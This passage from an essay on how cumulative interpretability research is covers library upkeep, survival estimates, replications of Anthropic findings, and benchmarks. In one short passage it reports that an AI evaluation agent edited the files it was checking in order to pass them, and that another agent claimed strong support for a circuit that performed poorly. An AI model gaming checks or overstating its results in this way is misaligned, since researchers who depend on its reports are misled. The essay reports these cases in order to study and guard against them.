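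Package files don't record some forms of dependence. Nanda based the main features of TransformerLens on Garcon, an internal tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic. TransformerLens doesn't list Garcon as a dependency because people outside Anthropic couldn't install Garcon. The dependency graph also omits websites. Chanin and colleagues report that Neuronpedia relies heavily on SAELens and uses nnsight to run several of its models.

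### Handovers and redesigns

TransformerLens has had at least four lead maintainers. Joseph Bloom led it after Nanda, and in spring 2024 asked the software engineer Bryce Meyer to take over. Many changes proposed by users had long been waiting for a reply. Meyer wrote in *TransformerLens 2.0* that within a month the project had dealt with all of them and merged around 30, from about 20 people. The backlog suggests that the library had too few maintainers to keep up with its users' contributions.

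In February 2026, Meyer's former colleague Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer. He had learned about the library from Meyer and had started contributing a few months earlier. Both successors were experienced software engineers, which probably helped with the later redesign.

Before version 3.0, TransformerLens had its own implementation of every model it supported, so researchers could run the same analysis code on any of them. But adding a new kind of model meant rewriting it inside the library, and any difference from the original could cause errors. Support fell behind the models that people wanted to study. The new version leaves the original Hugging Face model as it is and uses a small adapter to locate each part. When Larson announced *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) in April, this approach covered 48 model architectures, compared with about two dozen model families in version 2.0.

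Meyer had suggested a general wrapper for Hugging Face models two years earlier, as one of several possible solutions, and later did much of the design work for version 3. The redesign therefore continued earlier work, although a user comparing the old and new loading code might think it was a replacement.

SAELens changed faster. By convention, the first number in a package's version goes up when old code may stop working. piwheels' *sae-lens* page shows that SAELens went from version 0.1.0 on 6 April 2024 to 6.0.0 on 14 July 2025. Six such changes in 15 months meant repeated work for anyone who kept their code up to date.

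The SAELens developers say in their migration guide that they removed old training options in version 6 because the best ways of training sparse autoencoders had changed so quickly. They kept one recipe for setting an autoencoder's starting values, which they credit to Anthropic's April 2024 update, the same informal update that *Scaling Monosemanticity* referred readers to. People who train a sparse autoencoder with SAELens now use part of that recipe whether or not they cite it, so code can reveal a dependence on informal work that reference lists miss.

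Circuit-tracer moved to nnsight in version 0.3.0 and could then handle more models, since users no longer had to wait for TransformerLens to support a model. They still need transcoders for the model and a short file that describes where the model's parts are. Circuit-tracer became part of Decode Research in February 2026.

### When to call a library abandoned

A simple rule is to call a library abandoned after 12 months without a fix or a release. The date of abandonment should be the day the 12 months end. If researchers dated it back to the last fix, packages that had recently stopped receiving updates would still count as active, and survival would look better than it is.

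The rule wrongly classifies finished tools as abandoned. A script that converts dictionaries from one file format to another may need no changes for years. One way to check whether a package still works is to install it on a new computer with current versions of its dependencies and run its own tests or tutorial. If they work, the package is better described as dormant than abandoned.

Even a finished tool can break when a package it depends on changes. The TransformerLens developers released version 2.9.1 only because an outside dependency had changed, according to the project's *Releases* page. The fix added a single package to the list of requirements, but a library with no maintainer wouldn't have received it.

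The opposite error is to mistake automatic activity for upkeep. Many projects use programs that update version numbers or publish a release after every small change. SAELens had about 145 releases in its first 15 months. Some were substantial, but SAELens' *Releases* (2025) page lists only one change for version 6.20.1, a fix to the process that publishes the package. An abandoned project could look active indefinitely if a program updates its dependencies every week. The rule should therefore ignore commits (saved sets of changes to the code) from automated accounts and count only releases that change what the software does or keep it working.

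An active library can also have neglected parts. recurrentlens (2026), a library for Mamba and similar models, was started partly because problems with SAELens's support for Mamba had been open since October 2024. SAELens published dozens of releases during that time, but its Mamba support may have been effectively abandoned.

### Reliance on a few people

Many libraries depend on one or two people, who may change jobs or lose interest. A project's bus factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall it. A rough indicator is the development distribution score, which is 1 minus the share of commits made by the most active contributor. Ecosyste.ms listed a score of 0.271 for *pyvene* in April 2025, which means that one of its 17 contributors had made about 73% of the 476 commits.

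This doesn't mean pyvene was about to fail. TransformerLens has survived several changes of leadership, and one large commit may matter more than 50 small ones. It would be more informative to count the people who can approve changes and publish releases and have done so in the past year. Package pages are unreliable for this. The introduction to the TransformerLens documentation lists Meyer and Larson as maintainers, but its credits section still lists only Meyer.

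One organisation may also support several libraries, as Decode Research does with Neuronpedia, SAELens and circuit-tracer. This makes it easier to keep them compatible, and David Chanin, who leads SAELens development, also contributed to circuit-tracer. But if Decode Research lost its funding, the upkeep of all three could decline at once. A survival study that treated them as independent would underestimate that risk.

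### Estimating how long packages survive

In a hypothetical set of ten interpretability packages, developers abandoned three at 12, 18 and 30 months after release. The other seven are still active at 15, 20, 24, 36, 36, 40 and 48 months. Under the 12-month rule, the package abandoned at month 12 never received a fix after its first release.

Seven of the ten packages are still active, but three of those seven are less than 30 months old and could be abandoned before they reach that age. The 70% still active is therefore not a reliable estimate of survival past 30 months.

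Survival analysis can account for this, and it also suits measures of dictionary reuse. For each age at which developers abandoned a package, the standard form, the Kaplan-Meier method, calculates what share of the packages under observation at that age continued. It then multiplies these shares together.

| Age in months | Packages under observation | Abandoned | Share that continued | Estimated survival |
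|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 18 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.63 |

By month 18, one package has been lost to abandonment and another, which is only 15 months old, has left the calculation because its later history hasn't happened yet. Eight remain. By month 30, the packages aged 20 and 24 months have left too, along with the one abandoned at month 18. The estimate for survival past 30 months is

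9/10 × 7/8 × 4/5 = 0.63.

The simple share is higher because it treats the three young packages as if they had already reached 30 months. Leaving them out would give 4/7, or 0.57, which is too low because it ignores that all three lasted at least 15 months.

Ten packages are too few for a firm conclusion. A 95% confidence interval for the estimate runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The method also assumes that the young packages will fare about as well as the older ones did at the same age. If developers now start more packages that they never intend to maintain, the estimate will be too high.

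The results depend as much on which packages are chosen as on the calculation. Neuronpedia (2026) launched the Interpretability Explorer, a directory of tools that users can add to. The directory is convenient, but people are unlikely to add tools that stopped working years ago, so its older entries will mostly be tools that still work. A safer sample would be every package announced in interpretability papers in a given year, including those since abandoned.

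### What happened to research code in other fields

Nobody has measured the upkeep, abandonment and dependencies of interpretability libraries, but there is evidence from neighbouring fields. Alrashedy and Binjahlan (2023), in *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?*, started with about 10,000 software engineering papers and found 309 links to repositories created by the papers' authors. Only four of the links were dead in 2021, but many researchers had never updated their code after publishing it, often despite requests from users.

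A study that checked only whether links worked would therefore have reported that 99% of these repositories survived. GitHub keeps abandoned code online for free, so a working link is very weak evidence that anyone maintains the code.

The issues that users post show what upkeep involves. Alrashedy and Binjahlan read the first issue posted on each repository. About 36% concerned trouble installing or building the software, and another 28% reported bugs. In the 47 repositories where the owner had answered at least one issue, owners answered only 41% of issues, after an average of about 23 days. These figures probably miss some replies, because authors often created a repository under an anonymous account and later answered from a personal one.

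Some of these repositories didn't need upkeep because they held only the data and scripts behind a paper's results, which arguably should stay as they were. But 236 were tools that their authors presented for others to use, and ignored installation problems in those tools are a barrier to building on the work.

Links are a bigger problem in language-processing research. In *Shoulders of Giants*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2024) examined 430 papers from 2020 to 2023 that had promised to release data, code, a language model or a tool. They followed every link and recorded a dead end if a paper gave no link, the link failed or the repository lacked what the paper had promised. Dead ends were common for data, especially in languages with few digital resources, but less common for code. Some of the tools were no longer maintained.

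Where researchers put their work may explain part of the difference. The papers released code in 167 places, 153 of them on GitHub. They released tools in 60 places, 44 of them on other sites, mostly personal or institutional web pages, which can vanish when a researcher changes university. Ranathunga and colleagues clicked each link only once, so a few of the dead links may have been temporarily down. They also counted a repository as complete if it had any relevant files and didn't test whether the code worked, so the true share of unusable releases could be higher.

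Interpretability's main libraries are in better condition than most of this code. For example, nnsight's developers published version 0.8.4 in November 2026. But these libraries are well known because people kept using them, so the code that accompanies an ordinary interpretability paper may be no better maintained than code in software engineering.

### When replacing a library is progress

Survival studies count a replaced library as a loss, even if its replacement keeps everything useful about it. Researchers can find out whether the replacement does this by checking what happened to the old library's functions and users.

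Version 3 of TransformerLens makes a good test case, because the migration guide for TransformerLens lists what changed:

| Function in version 2 | What happened in version 3 |
|---|---|
| Recording and changing activations, generating text | Works as before |
| Names for places inside the model | New names, but the old ones still work |
| Adjusting the model's weights when loading it | Off by default, available on request |
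| Options to split a model across several devices or load only its first layers | Missing from the new loader |

Most of the functions carried over, and the new loader covers many more models. The change to weights needs the most care. The old loader simplified the weights in ways that changed the model's activations but not its predictions, so researchers who rerun an old experiment with the new loader may get different activations unless they turn on the compatibility mode. Checking only whether functions still exist would not detect this problem.

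It is harder to measure whether a library's users have moved to a new version. A new installation of NeuronScope, a command-line tool for tracing which parts of a model affect its answer, includes TransformerLens 3.6.0. NeuronScope's developers therefore appear to have moved to the new version, but their code still loads models through the old interface, which Larson plans to remove in the next major version. Package files alone would miss this, so a researcher also needs to check how the code loads models.

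Suppose 40 research groups used an old library in 2024. Two years later, 24 use its successor, six still use the old one and ten use neither. The retention rate is 24 of 40, or 60%. If seven of the ten groups that use neither have stopped doing interpretability research, excluding them raises the rate to 24 of 33, or 73%. The other three are worth checking, because they may have needed a function that the successor dropped.

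A library's functions can also survive after its users leave. Volunteers recreated Lucid's image-making methods for PyTorch in a library called Lucent, but many interpretability researchers have turned from image models to language models, which require different tools. The fall in Lucid's use reflects that change of subject more than any fault in the library.

Small tools can disappear without much harm. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* describes the plotting library PySvelte as unmaintained and keeps it only as a backup for a newer one, CircuitsVis. Abandoning a library would be a loss if people still used it and nobody took over its functions. Each group would then have to rebuild those functions or give up the research that needed them.

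### How cheap AI-written code changes the incentives

Sharing a library used to save other groups from writing the same code, but that benefit shrinks when an AI model can write a custom version in an afternoon. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote the initial code for IRTK, an interpretability library with more than 170 analysis modules. Its developer took inspiration from TransformerLens but built it on a different framework, and warns users that results may vary.

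Developers also have less reason to support what they share. The developer of saev, a package for sparse autoencoders, offers no formal support and suggests that users copy the code and ask a language model their questions. This may work well enough for users, but if each one fixes problems in a private copy, nobody else benefits.

AI also makes shared libraries easier to maintain. Writing adapters for new models was once among the library's most time-consuming jobs, and Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft them. A developer of SAELens used Claude to help add a new kind of sparse autoencoder. The nnsight project publishes instructions for AI agents, which could make it easier for an agent to use the library than to write its own.

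Easier coding will probably hurt small convenience libraries most. Larger ones are less threatened because they save users more than the work of writing code. For example, Larson's team compares the output of each TransformerLens adapter with the original model's, and users of a shared library find errors that its developers missed. A group with a private library has to do all its own checking, and a subtle mistake in how the code handles activations can produce plausible but false results.

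Measures of reuse will become harder to interpret too. IRTK's original idea came from TransformerLens, but IRTK doesn't need TransformerLens to run, so the dependency graph doesn't link them. If many groups had AI models rewrite existing tools, package data would show less and less reuse while the same ideas spread more widely. Searching new code for a library's distinctive function names would find some of these rewrites, and asking a sample of developers what they started from would find others.

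Survival estimates have a related problem. When anyone can produce a package in an afternoon, the number of packages that nobody else uses is likely to rise, and most of them won't last. A separate estimate for packages with at least one outside user would show whether the libraries other people rely on are also disappearing sooner.

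## Measuring how often findings are replicated and then extended

Counts of citations, downloads and dependencies show whether people rely on earlier work, but not whether that work is right. Researchers can use a well-maintained library to extend a false finding. Someone has to replicate the finding to check whether it is right.

Research comes closest to being cumulative when a finding is successfully replicated and then extended. A replication alone adds no new result, but it gives the researchers who extend the finding good reason to trust it. Without a replication, the extension may rest on an error.

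### Ways to retest a finding

The easiest test is to rerun the original code on the same model and data. This shows whether the code produces the published numbers, but it repeats any mistakes in the code.

A more demanding test is to reimplement the experiment by writing new code from the paper's description. Two teams are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, so a bug in either version tends to make their results differ. Reimplementing also exposes details that the paper left out. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) retested a finding from Anthropic that depended on steering a model, but the original paper didn't say how strongly to steer. Jacopin tried eight strengths, and the best one ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the set-up.

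Researchers can also test the finding on a different model, to learn how widely it holds.

A failed attempt to replicate or extend a finding can mean different things. If the original code doesn't run, the finding may still be true. If a reimplementation fails, either the finding is wrong or the paper omitted something important. If the finding doesn't appear in another model, the claim about the original model can still be correct.

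Researchers label these tests inconsistently, so it is safer to record what they did than what they called it. In the *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, an information retrieval conference, "reproducibility" means a test by a different team with a different set-up, but other researchers use the word for rerunning the same code.

### Coding replications and extensions

The unit to count is the finding, because one paper may report several. The first step is to draw a random sample of papers from the interpretability list and write each main finding as a sentence that names the model it concerns. The next is to search for later tests of each finding, starting with citations that the codebook labels "tests". Many replications are blog posts or code repositories, so the search has to cover those too.

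One study can test several findings. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied a new method to a task for which other researchers had described a GPT-2 circuit in 2023. The method found interpretable structure, but parts of it differed from the 2023 circuit. A coder would record a success for the method and a partial result for the circuit.

The record of each test should include its date, type and outcome. Four outcomes cover most cases: the test confirmed the finding, confirmed part of it, didn't detect it, or contradicted it. If the test didn't detect the finding, the record should also include the smallest effect the test could have detected, since a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

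The record should also include a grade for how independent each replication is. In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published work in which researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, replicated and extended Anthropic's circuit tracing. This is stronger evidence than a test by Anthropic alone, but weaker than a test by researchers with no tie to the company.

The last step is to look for extensions that appeared after the replication and assume the finding is true. If a paper both tests and extends a finding, it makes sense to count it separately, because nobody else has yet relied on the test.

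Suppose a researcher codes 200 findings (all the figures in this example are invented). Other groups successfully replicated 30 of them, and researchers later extended 12 of those 30. Nobody replicated the other 170, but researchers extended 50 of them anyway. The rates are

replicated: 30 / 200 = 15%

extended after replication: 12 / 30 = 40%

extended without replication: 50 / 170 = 29%.

Replicated findings were more likely to lead to further work, but this doesn't prove that replication was the cause. With only 30 replicated findings, the gap of 11 percentage points could easily be chance: its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 29 points. Well-known findings may also attract more replications and more extensions, as in this breakdown of the same 200:

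| Kind of finding | Replicated | Extended after replication | Not replicated | Extended anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 15 | 9 (60%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Obscure | 15 | 3 (20%) | 130 | 26 (20%) |
| Total | 30 | 12 (40%) | 170 | 50 (29%) |

Replication makes no difference within either group. The totals differ only because half of the replicated findings were well known, compared with about a quarter of the others.

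Timing can distort the comparison too. If someone replicates a finding two years after publication, less time is left for anyone to extend it. A fairer method is to match each replicated finding with an unreplicated one of the same age, and follow both for the same period from the date of the replication.

Starting from the extensions may be more useful for judging whether research is cumulative. In this invented field, researchers extended 62 of the 200 findings, and only 12 of those 62 (19%) had been replicated first.

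### Whether models plan their rhymes

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When they suppressed those features and injected one for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at that line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

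Outsiders can't rerun this experiment because both the model and the transcoder are private. They have to use other models, so they can show that the finding doesn't apply to every model, but they can't refute the original result.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. The evidence of planning was clearer on simpler tasks. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest model was consistently good at this, and its features for "accountant" helped cause the choice of "an". The test was only partly independent of Anthropic, since Ameisen works there and Hanna did the research in its fellowship programme.

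Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three model families at more than ten sizes. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline, especially in the largest models. To check whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, a technique called activation patching. This affected only Gemma-3-27B, which switched to the other rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer. The other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line. Size alone can't explain the difference, because one of those models, Llama-3.1-70B, is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui then traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads.

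Jacopin split the original finding into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and the newline holds a plan for the rhyme. The tests used open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The first claim held, but the position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word.

Jacopin couldn't replicate the other two claims. In one test, steering at the newline made the injected word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but it didn't change the rhyme at the end. In another, Jacopin replaced all of the newline's activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The model switched to that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a switching rate as low as 1.4%, so this is strong evidence that the model tested, Gemma 2 2B, doesn't plan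 rhymes at the newline. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, not a refutation.

Splitting the finding also showed that a similar earlier experiment, which Jacopin had described as replicating Anthropic's result, had confirmed only the first claim. The new study found that the earlier code had read the wrong activations, which made rhyme features look active when they weren't.

Later descriptions of a replication can be misleading too. Jacopin writes that Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen-3, although they concluded that the models did little of it. A coder should therefore take the outcome from the replication itself.

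These papers are good evidence that the field can correct itself, because they narrowed a prominent claim within about 18 months. Two of them also added new results, but those results appeared in the same papers as the tests, so they don't yet show other researchers building on a replicated finding.

### Whether models notice injected thoughts

Replications of another Anthropic finding have conflicted. In 2025, Jack Lindsey added the direction for a concept to Claude's activations, told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. To pass, the model had to answer coherently, report a thought immediately and name the right concept. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time.

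*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) broadly replicated the effect in two large open models, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Llama 3.1 405B reported an injected thought in 31.7% of its usable answers, and in none of the 50 trials without an injection. But it named the right concept in at most 12.9% of its usable answers. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models can detect something unusual without reliably identifying it.

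Some of the "yes" answers may have come from a general tendency to agree. In 29% of trials with one setting, Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands. But at the layers that Lederman and Mahowald considered most reliable, the models reported injected thoughts more often than they made false claims like this.

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, reports no successes in 400 trials on the same Llama model. It counted a trial as a success only if the answer met all of Lindsey's criteria. It also used only two concepts and a compressed copy of the model, which the post acknowledges might have affected the result. Injecting the concepts at layers 70 to 100 of the model's 126 may also help explain the result, since Lederman and Mahowald got their best results much earlier in the model.

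Both results could be right. The finding replicated if the model only has to report a thought more often when one was injected than when none was, but not if it also has to name the concept immediately. Coders should choose the criterion before they look at the results, so that they can't pick whichever one favours their side.

Replication counts should record whether an effect was reproduced separately from how it was interpreted. *Introspection or entropy?* and *Introspection or confusion?* describe replications in open models that reproduced the reported effect but raised doubts about whether it was introspection. *Introspection or confusion?* attributes it to noise from the steering. A single label of success or failure would either hide this disagreement or wrongly imply that the effect was absent.

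### How a checklist finds failures in over 90% of projects

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that runs the code behind interpretability research and checks the results. They tested it on 30 research outputs: ten repositories written by human researchers, ten attempts by AI agents to replicate known results, and ten answers by AI agents to open-ended questions.

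Over 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure. This sounds like a replication crisis, but it mostly reflects how the checklist works. There were ten reproducibility items, plus an eleventh for projects with a demo, and failing any one of them counted as a failure. The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of items on the whole checklist. If a project had that chance of passing each of ten independent items, its chance of passing them all would be

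0.789¹⁰ ≈ 9%,

so 91% of such projects would have at least one failure. Real items aren't independent, and those on code quality had especially high failure rates, but the calculation shows how a fairly good pass rate can produce an alarming headline.

The system also ran each evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time. If a sound project has a 95% chance of passing each item in each run, and the results are independent, its chance of passing ten items in all three runs is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so nearly four in five sound projects would fail.

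Some failures also matter much more than others. The human judges agreed with MechEvalAgent only 30% to 40% of the time on whether any code duplicated other code without adding anything, mainly because they didn't object to copied blocks that ran on different inputs. Two human-written repositories had more serious faults. One lacked the code for two of its paper's experiments, and the other had a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing bracket. These faults make the work harder to build on but don't show that its findings are false.

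The human judges were three of the study's authors, with only one judging each output. They agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of items overall. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 others. Judges with no stake in the system would be a stronger check.

The items most relevant to measuring cumulativeness were whether a fresh run produced numbers within 5% of the originals and whether it led to the same conclusions. Reporting these separately from the other items would keep untidy code from being mistaken for a failed replication.

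### Finding the tests that people have run

In April 2026, the makers of Neuronpedia introduced the Interpretability Explorer, which covers papers, replications and tools (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). They say people often ask whether anyone has replicated a given paper, and the Explorer is partly meant to answer that question. Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer* page still labels it a beta.

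They also publicised MechInterp-Replication, a set of tools Zach Goldfine built for replicating interpretability papers. A user asks an AI coding agent to replicate a paper on a chosen model, then submits the results to a shared repository. Some replications can run on a laptop. Goldfine's first replication was a draft that used six open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, to replicate an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts.

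Neuronpedia plans to list the tool's replications in the Explorer, which would give researchers dates and outcomes in a standard format. But Lin and colleagues still want the tool to produce code that others can rerun and to cover larger models, and they want its results compared with replications done by hand. Until someone makes that comparison, its results are better treated as provisional. Researchers also can't calculate a replication rate from the Explorer, because it contains only what people chose to add.

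Even a perfect directory would miss tests that nobody published. A researcher who can't reproduce a result has to rule out a mistake of their own before saying so, which takes time and rarely leads to a paper. Suppose researchers attempt 100 replications, of which 60 succeed, and publish half of the successes but only a quarter of the failures. The published record would then contain 30 successes and 10 failures, a success rate of 75% instead of 60%. The bias could also run the other way, since researchers may be more tempted to publish a post saying that a famous result doesn't replicate than one confirming it.

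New venues are making failed replications easier to publish. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a reproducibility challenge in 2026 that invited negative results, partly because narrow critical studies often lacked a suitable venue. NeurIPS has a reproducibility track that accepts confirmations, partial replications and failures. If more failures are published after 2026, the reason may be these new venues rather than worse research.

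Asking researchers about their unpublished attempts would help fill the gap. It would be more reliable to commission replications of a random sample of findings and promise in advance to publish every outcome.

### What cheap replication by AI agents changes

AI agents could make such a project practical. Bai and colleagues' human judges needed an average of 3.35 hours to evaluate a human-written repository, while MechEvalAgent took about an hour. *Mechanist* describes a system of agents that reproduced 16 recent interpretability papers. Human evaluators gave the system's work average scores of 83% to 92% on the use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis, higher than Claude Code's scores on the same papers. These scores don't measure how many of the 16 papers' findings held up.

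Agents may be too ready to confirm famous results. Bai and colleagues asked an agent to find the well-known circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. The circuit it found scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, but the agent still wrote that the evidence strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes repeat conclusions from their training data. In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access. One safeguard would be to include some altered findings that are known to be false and count how many the agents confirm.

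Twenty replications by the same model may share a mistake, so they shouldn't count as 20 independent tests. The record of each replication should list the model and tools used.

If agents retest every new paper automatically, the replication rate could approach 100% even if no researcher reads the results. The rate would then be a poor measure of whether the field builds on itself. A better measure would be whether researchers stop extending findings that failed to replicate, and whether they adopt the narrower version of findings that replicated only in part.

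Easier replication would also make it possible to test whether replication leads to extension. Someone could take a large set of unreplicated findings, choose half at random, replicate them and publicise the results. Random selection would spread well-known findings about evenly between the two halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the extension rate from 29% to 40%, the experiment would need about 290 findings in each half. Replicating that many would be a huge task for human researchers, but it may soon be realistic for agents.

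## Choosing comparison fields and setting the baseline

In the invented field of 200 findings, researchers extended 62, but only 19% of those had been replicated first. It is hard to judge whether that is low without the same figure for other fields. Interpretability would look careful if the figure for machine translation were 5%, but the sceptics would have a strong case if it were 60%.

Benchmark-driven fields are the obvious comparison. Every team in such a field attempts the same task under the same scoring rule, so outsiders can use the published scores to see which methods did better and whether methods are improving. This is difficult in interpretability.

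### How benchmarks reorganised AI research

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this system through interviews, archives and publication data. They distinguish two ways of judging work in a field. In organic evaluation, researchers slowly decide what a claim is worth through peer review, theory and citation. In formal evaluation, researchers score every method on one or a few measures chosen in advance.

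Until the late 1980s, AI researchers relied on organic evaluation, and it worked badly. Rival camps disagreed about what intelligence was and demonstrated their ideas on toy problems. The US defence research agency DARPA gave a few elite groups large grants with few conditions. Then the groups failed to deliver the systems they had promised, and the funding largely stopped.

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate would win the grant, and all of them had to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants, and a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University. Years of argument had not settled which approach was better, but when DARPA invited five more teams the next year,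 the statistical approach won decisively.

Similar contests spread to information retrieval and computer vision. Leaderboards showed the best score over time, so a small rise looked like steady progress and a jump suggested a major innovation. Eventually a paper needed a record score to have much chance of acceptance at the main machine-learning conferences. The rule about sharing methods probably mattered as much as the scores, because it gave losing teams something to build on, whereas the scores showed only that they had lost.

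Benchmarks worked surprisingly well in machine learning, even though researchers put test data online and competed on it for years. Statisticians recommend locking test data away, and this practice should have produced models that did well only on the test. Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, investigates why it didn't ruin the field. Hardt's main answer, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is that model rankings carried over from one dataset to another even though scores did not. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, tended to do better on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as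 on ImageNet.

Later researchers could therefore rely on the finding that one design beat another, even if the exact margin meant little. Hardt thinks this is less true of language models, because they train on huge collections of web text and one model may have seen more material like the test than its rival. Many current benchmarks also combine scores from many tasks, and adding a weak model can change the order of the top models. Image classification in the 2010s is thus a clearer example of a benchmark-driven field than today's language-model leaderboards.

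### Whether a leaderboard is the right standard

A field's benchmark scores can rise while its researchers explore only a narrow range of methods. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network, but its developers trained a far larger version on graphics chips. Koch and Peterson found that research on neural networks then grew rapidly while research on other machine-learning methods stagnated. They attribute this partly to benchmarks, because the safest way to get a record score is to slightly modify the current best model.

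*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, adds that benchmarks and neural networks reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks' opacity made them harder to judge in any other way. A field in this state would score well on most measures of cumulativeness even if its researchers had stopped looking for anything better, because they would all be building on the same few models.

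Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, argue that benchmarks penalise ideas whose value shows only later. One of their examples is the LSTM, a neural network for sequences published in 1997. It attracted few citations for years while the field favoured a rival method that scored better on the benchmarks of the day, but it later powered widely used voice assistants. They concede that nobody can observe the ideas that were abandoned because of benchmarks. All their examples eventually succeeded, so they are better evidence that benchmarks delay good ideas than that benchmarks eliminate them.

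Lotfi and colleagues' second argument applies directly to interpretability. They say that people first have to agree on what makes a system interpretable, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird has a right answer no matter who does the scoring. If researchers adopt a benchmark before they agree, they may make rapid progress towards the wrong goal.

This is only partly convincing. People do have to settle what counts as a good explanation, but whether a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour is a question of fact. Still, explanations can accumulate without a leaderboard. Retesting considerably narrowed Anthropic's claim about rhyme planning, and it didn't require a shared score.

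The best defense of benchmarks is that without shared tests, nobody can tell whether a new method refines an old one or just replaces it. In steering research, for example, *AxBench* (2025) introduced a benchmark on which simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders. A few months later, *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) attributed this result to how *AxBench* selected features. With a better selection rule, sparse autoencoders' steering scores nearly tripled. At one layer, the autoencoders beat every other method that works on activations, and at another they reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

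In 2026 *Steering LLMs?* went further and reported that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Because the 2025 reply used the same test, readers can see that researchers found a specific fault and largely fixed it. With a different test, readers couldn't have told whether the tool had improved or the test had become easier.

The two positions are compatible. Lotfi and colleagues, including Fazl Barez, want to keep benchmarks but add other ways of judging research, and Barez also co-wrote the call for common protocols in interpretability. This suggests setting the baseline with two comparison fields, one driven by benchmarks and one without a dominant benchmark.

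### Interpretability's own benchmarks

Interpretability now has several benchmarks, and successive papers report results on the same ones. But they often change the test, which makes the scores hard to compare.

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, set up one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable. On the second track, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. The circuit track is based on faithfulness, which compares a circuit with the full model:

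faithfulness = (circuit's score − floor) / (full model's score − floor).

The score measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The floor is the model's score when researchers replace every component's activations with ones from a different input. If the full model scores 4, the floor is −4 and a circuit scores 2, the circuit recovers 6 of the 8 points between the floor and the full model, so its faithfulness is 0.75.

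MIB calculates faithfulness for circuits of nine sizes and summarises the results in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and it is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better because it means the circuits behave more like the full model.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a contest on MIB with a hidden test set. Only four teams entered, submitting ten methods in total. One entry, described by Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, changed how a program chooses which connections to keep. On CPR, it beat EAP-IG, one of the strongest existing methods, in seven of nine combinations of model and task. On CMD, it won three, tied three and lost three.

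Most interpretability research lacks this kind of record. Anyone can see that the new method is better at finding circuits that perform the task, but not clearly better at finding ones that match the model. The record is weaker evidence that outsiders use the benchmark, because Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both the entry and the report on the contest.

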